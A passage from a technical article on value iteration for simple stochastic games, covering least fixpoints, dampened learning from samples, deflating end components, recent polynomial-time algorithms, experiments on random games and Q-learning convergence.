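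The operator has the same two properties as the operator of an MDP. If u ≤ v, each action is worth at most as much under u as under v, so the minimum over actions is too. If u ≤ v + d, each action is worth at most d more under u than under v, so the minimum is also at most d more.

The value of the game is also the least fixpoint, as we can show from the results for MDPs. By induction, fⁿ(0) is the expected reward that the agent can guarantee in n steps. Later rewards are never negative, so the agent can guarantee fⁿ(0) for every n, and these vectors increase to μf. If the opponent fixes, in each of its states, an action that attains the minimum at μf, the agent faces an MDP whose operator has μf as a fixpoint. The agent's best return in this MDP is the operator's least fixpoint, which is at most μf. Hence the agent can get arbitrarily close to μf, and the opponent can prevent it from getting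 more.

### Learning a game from samples

Suppose the reward for leaving from A is random with mean 2, and the first few trials give an estimate of 3. As in the loop, value iteration then reaches values that are too high, (3, 3, 6), and stays there even after the estimate falls to 2.

For games, the 2025 paper proves convergence only if the program collects enough samples between updates to keep the sum of all errors finite. Its proof for MDPs doesn't need this condition, but it merges end components, which requires all states in an end component to have the same value. In our game, A, B and C form an end component, but their values are 2, 2 and 6 because the opponent can stop the agent from getting from A to C.

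The 2026 proof avoids merging. As the previous section described, Baldan and colleagues first prove convergence for sampled MDPs, using an enlarged MDP as an upper bound. For a game, they fix an optimal policy of the opponent in the true game. In the example, this policy always moves from B to A. Fixing it removes the opponent's other options, so each estimated operator of the game lies below the corresponding operator of an estimated MDP. If both iterations start from the same vector, the one for the game stays below the one for the MDP, which converges to the least fixpoint of the true MDP. This fixpoint is μf because the fixed policy is optimal. The game's iterates also cannot remain below μf by a fixed amount, since this half of the result holds for all monotone and non-expansive approximations. The opponent's policy is used only in the proof, so the program does not need it.

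As with MDPs, the estimates must not contain transitions or rewards that the true game lacks. The theorem also covers chaotic updates that satisfy the fairness condition.

Baldan and colleagues see a further use for dampening in computing behavioural metrics, which measure how differently two probabilistic systems behave. Computing such a distance can be reduced to solving a simple stochastic game. A tiny change in a transition probability can change the distance drastically, so others had proposed more robust definitions. With dampening, one can keep the original definition and approach the true distance as the estimates improve.

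### Which states can we merge?

If we know the game and want guaranteed bounds, we can again iterate from below and from above. But as in MDPs, end components can keep the upper sequence too high. In our game, an upper sequence that starts at (10, 10, 10) stays there.

Merging all three states would give them a common value of 6, which is wrong for A and B. Deflating all three to the agent's best exit gives (6, 6, 6), which is a valid upper bound but also a fixpoint, so the sequence stops again. Deflating only A and B gives the correct bounds (2, 2, 6), because the agent's only exit from that group has value 2.

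If the reward for leaving were 6 in A and 2 in C, the right group would be B and C. In a larger game, the exits lead to other states whose values we are still computing. We therefore need the values to find the right group, but we need the group to compute the values from above. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger, 2023) resolves this circular dependency with an algorithm that groups states only temporarily, according to its current estimates, and chooses new groups as the estimates improve.

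A wrong guess does no harm in our example. The opponent can always keep the play inside the group, where moves give no reward, so the agent can never get more than the value of its best exit. We could even deflate every end component in turn, but a game can have exponentially many of them.

Earlier stopping criteria for games covered only the probability of reaching a target. Křetínský and colleagues give the first ones for total and average reward. These objectives are harder because staying in a group of states can itself have value, so the algorithm has to compare the value of staying with that of leaving. The user can interrupt the algorithm at any time and still get valid bounds.

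Sound value iteration, which uses the probability that the process is still undecided, needs more extensive changes because it has no separate upper bound for each state to lower. Azeem and colleagues found that even groups of states with equal values were too coarse for it, so they had to work with smaller parts of end components. They present their extension as a theoretical step and do not claim it is faster than existing tools.

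### A polynomial algorithm

Linear programming solves MDPs but not games, because it cannot express the two players' opposite aims. One alternative is strategy iteration, which repeatedly improves one player's policy and computes the other's best response. It may take exponentially many rounds. According to Křetínský and colleagues, improving both policies in alternation may cycle forever.

Anne Condon studied the complexity of simple stochastic games in 1992, and for more than thirty years nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for them. In October 2026, OpenAI found a quasipolynomial-time algorithm, listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). For an input of length L, its running time is 2 to a power of order (log L)², which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential function. The algorithm solves average-reward games, which include games about reaching a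 target, because the target can give a reward of 1 per step forever.

A polynomial-time algorithm followed in November. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, lists it alongside the strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. A result on fixpoints by Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, shows why such an algorithm exists. They adapt a construction from OpenAI's work on linear programming to approximate the fixpoint of any contraction in the supremum metric, in time polynomial in the number of states, the number of digits required and log(1/(1 − q)), where q is the contraction factor. The number of updates in value iteration grows in proportion to 1/(1 − q) itself.

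To apply this to a game, we replace f with (1 − λ)f for a small λ > 0. The new function is a contraction, and its fixpoint rises to μf as λ tends to 0. λ may have to be exponentially small, but its logarithm is still of polynomial size. If the inputs are fractions, a close enough approximation determines the exact values, as with interval iteration.

The construction works because an update always moves the value of the worst state in the right direction. Let v be the fixpoint and suppose that x is furthest from v in state s, where it is too low by u. Then f(x)(s) is at least v(s) − qu, which is more than x(s) = v(s) − u, so the update raises the value of s. It may move the values of other states the wrong way, and we don't know which state is the worst, but the algorithm can combine the directions it finds at many different points.

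This is a theoretical advance, because the bound on the number of points grows like d⁶⁰ for d states. With 30 states, d⁶⁰ is already more than 10⁸⁸.

Lu and colleagues also give a strongly polynomial algorithm for games with a fixed number k of random states, where the next state is determined by chance alone. It removes these states one at a time by treating the value of each as an unknown, much like the method of guessing a single state's value. For a game of size N, the number of operations is on the order of N raised to a power proportional to 2ᵏ, so each additional random state roughly doubles the exponent.

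### Experiments on random games

Baldan and colleagues tested dampened iteration on 50 randomly generated games, each with 15 states per player and at most five actions per state. They scaled the largest value in each game to 1. They always used a dampening of 1/n and compared six learning rates. Two were constant, at 0.5 and 0.01. Two fell towards 0, one as 1/√n and the other very slowly, as 1/n^0.01. The fifth, 1 − 1/n, rose towards 1, and the sixth was a new random number between 0 and 1 at every step.

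The program sampled 30 transitions before each full step, but only one before each chaotic step, which updated one random state. So 30 chaotic steps used as much data and computation as one full step.

On this basis the two variants converged at almost the same speed, so chaotic iteration provided intermediate results without adding or saving work. The chain at the start of this section suggests why. If we pick its states at random, it takes 100 updates on average to hit the one state that can pass the reward on, so we need 10,000 in total, as many as with full updates. In that example the saving came from choosing a good order, and the experiments did not test any informed choice of states.

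Higher learning rates generally did better, with little difference between 1 − 1/n and 0.5. But small learning rates are meant to protect against irregular errors, like those that raised the value of a state with no way out from 0 to ½. Correct sampling does not produce such errors, so the experiments show the disadvantage of small rates but not the protection they are meant to provide.

They also leave out slow games, since Baldan and colleagues kept only those on which value iteration with the exact operator settled within 10,000 updates. For games, they do not compare dampening with restarts or with methods that return guaranteed intervals.

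### Q-learning

All the results on sampled processes assume that the program estimates the transition probabilities and that the resulting operators fₙ converge to f. Q-learning, one of the best-known methods of reinforcement learning, keeps no such estimates. It observes a single step from s to s′ with action a and reward r, and without discounting it then moves q(s,a) a fraction α of the way towards

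r + max over a′ of q(s′,a′).

This target depends on the latest sample, so it is right only on average and keeps fluctuating however long the program runs. The learning rate must therefore tend to 0, or the values would keep fluctuating too.

In the loop of A and B without an opponent, suppose the exit from A gives a reward of 4 or 0 with equal probability, and the learning rate for each action is 1 at its first trial, ½ at its second, ⅓ at its third and so on. If the first exit gives 4, then q(A, exit) = 4. The agent next tries the move from B to A, which gives q(B, move) = 4, and then the move from A to B, which gives q(A, move) = 4. Further trials of the exit bring q(A, exit) down towards its mean of 2, but once it is below 4, each move's value is updated from the other's, so both stay at 4. A greedy agent then moves between A and B forever and receives no reward.

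Baldan and colleagues note that existing convergence proofs for methods like Q-learning either assume a unique fixpoint, as with discounting, or show convergence to some fixpoint without identifying which one. Their own theorems allow learning rates that tend to 0, as Q-learning requires, and also hold for values q(s,a) when the program estimates the probabilities. They leave open whether dampening leads to the least fixpoint when the operators converge only on average.
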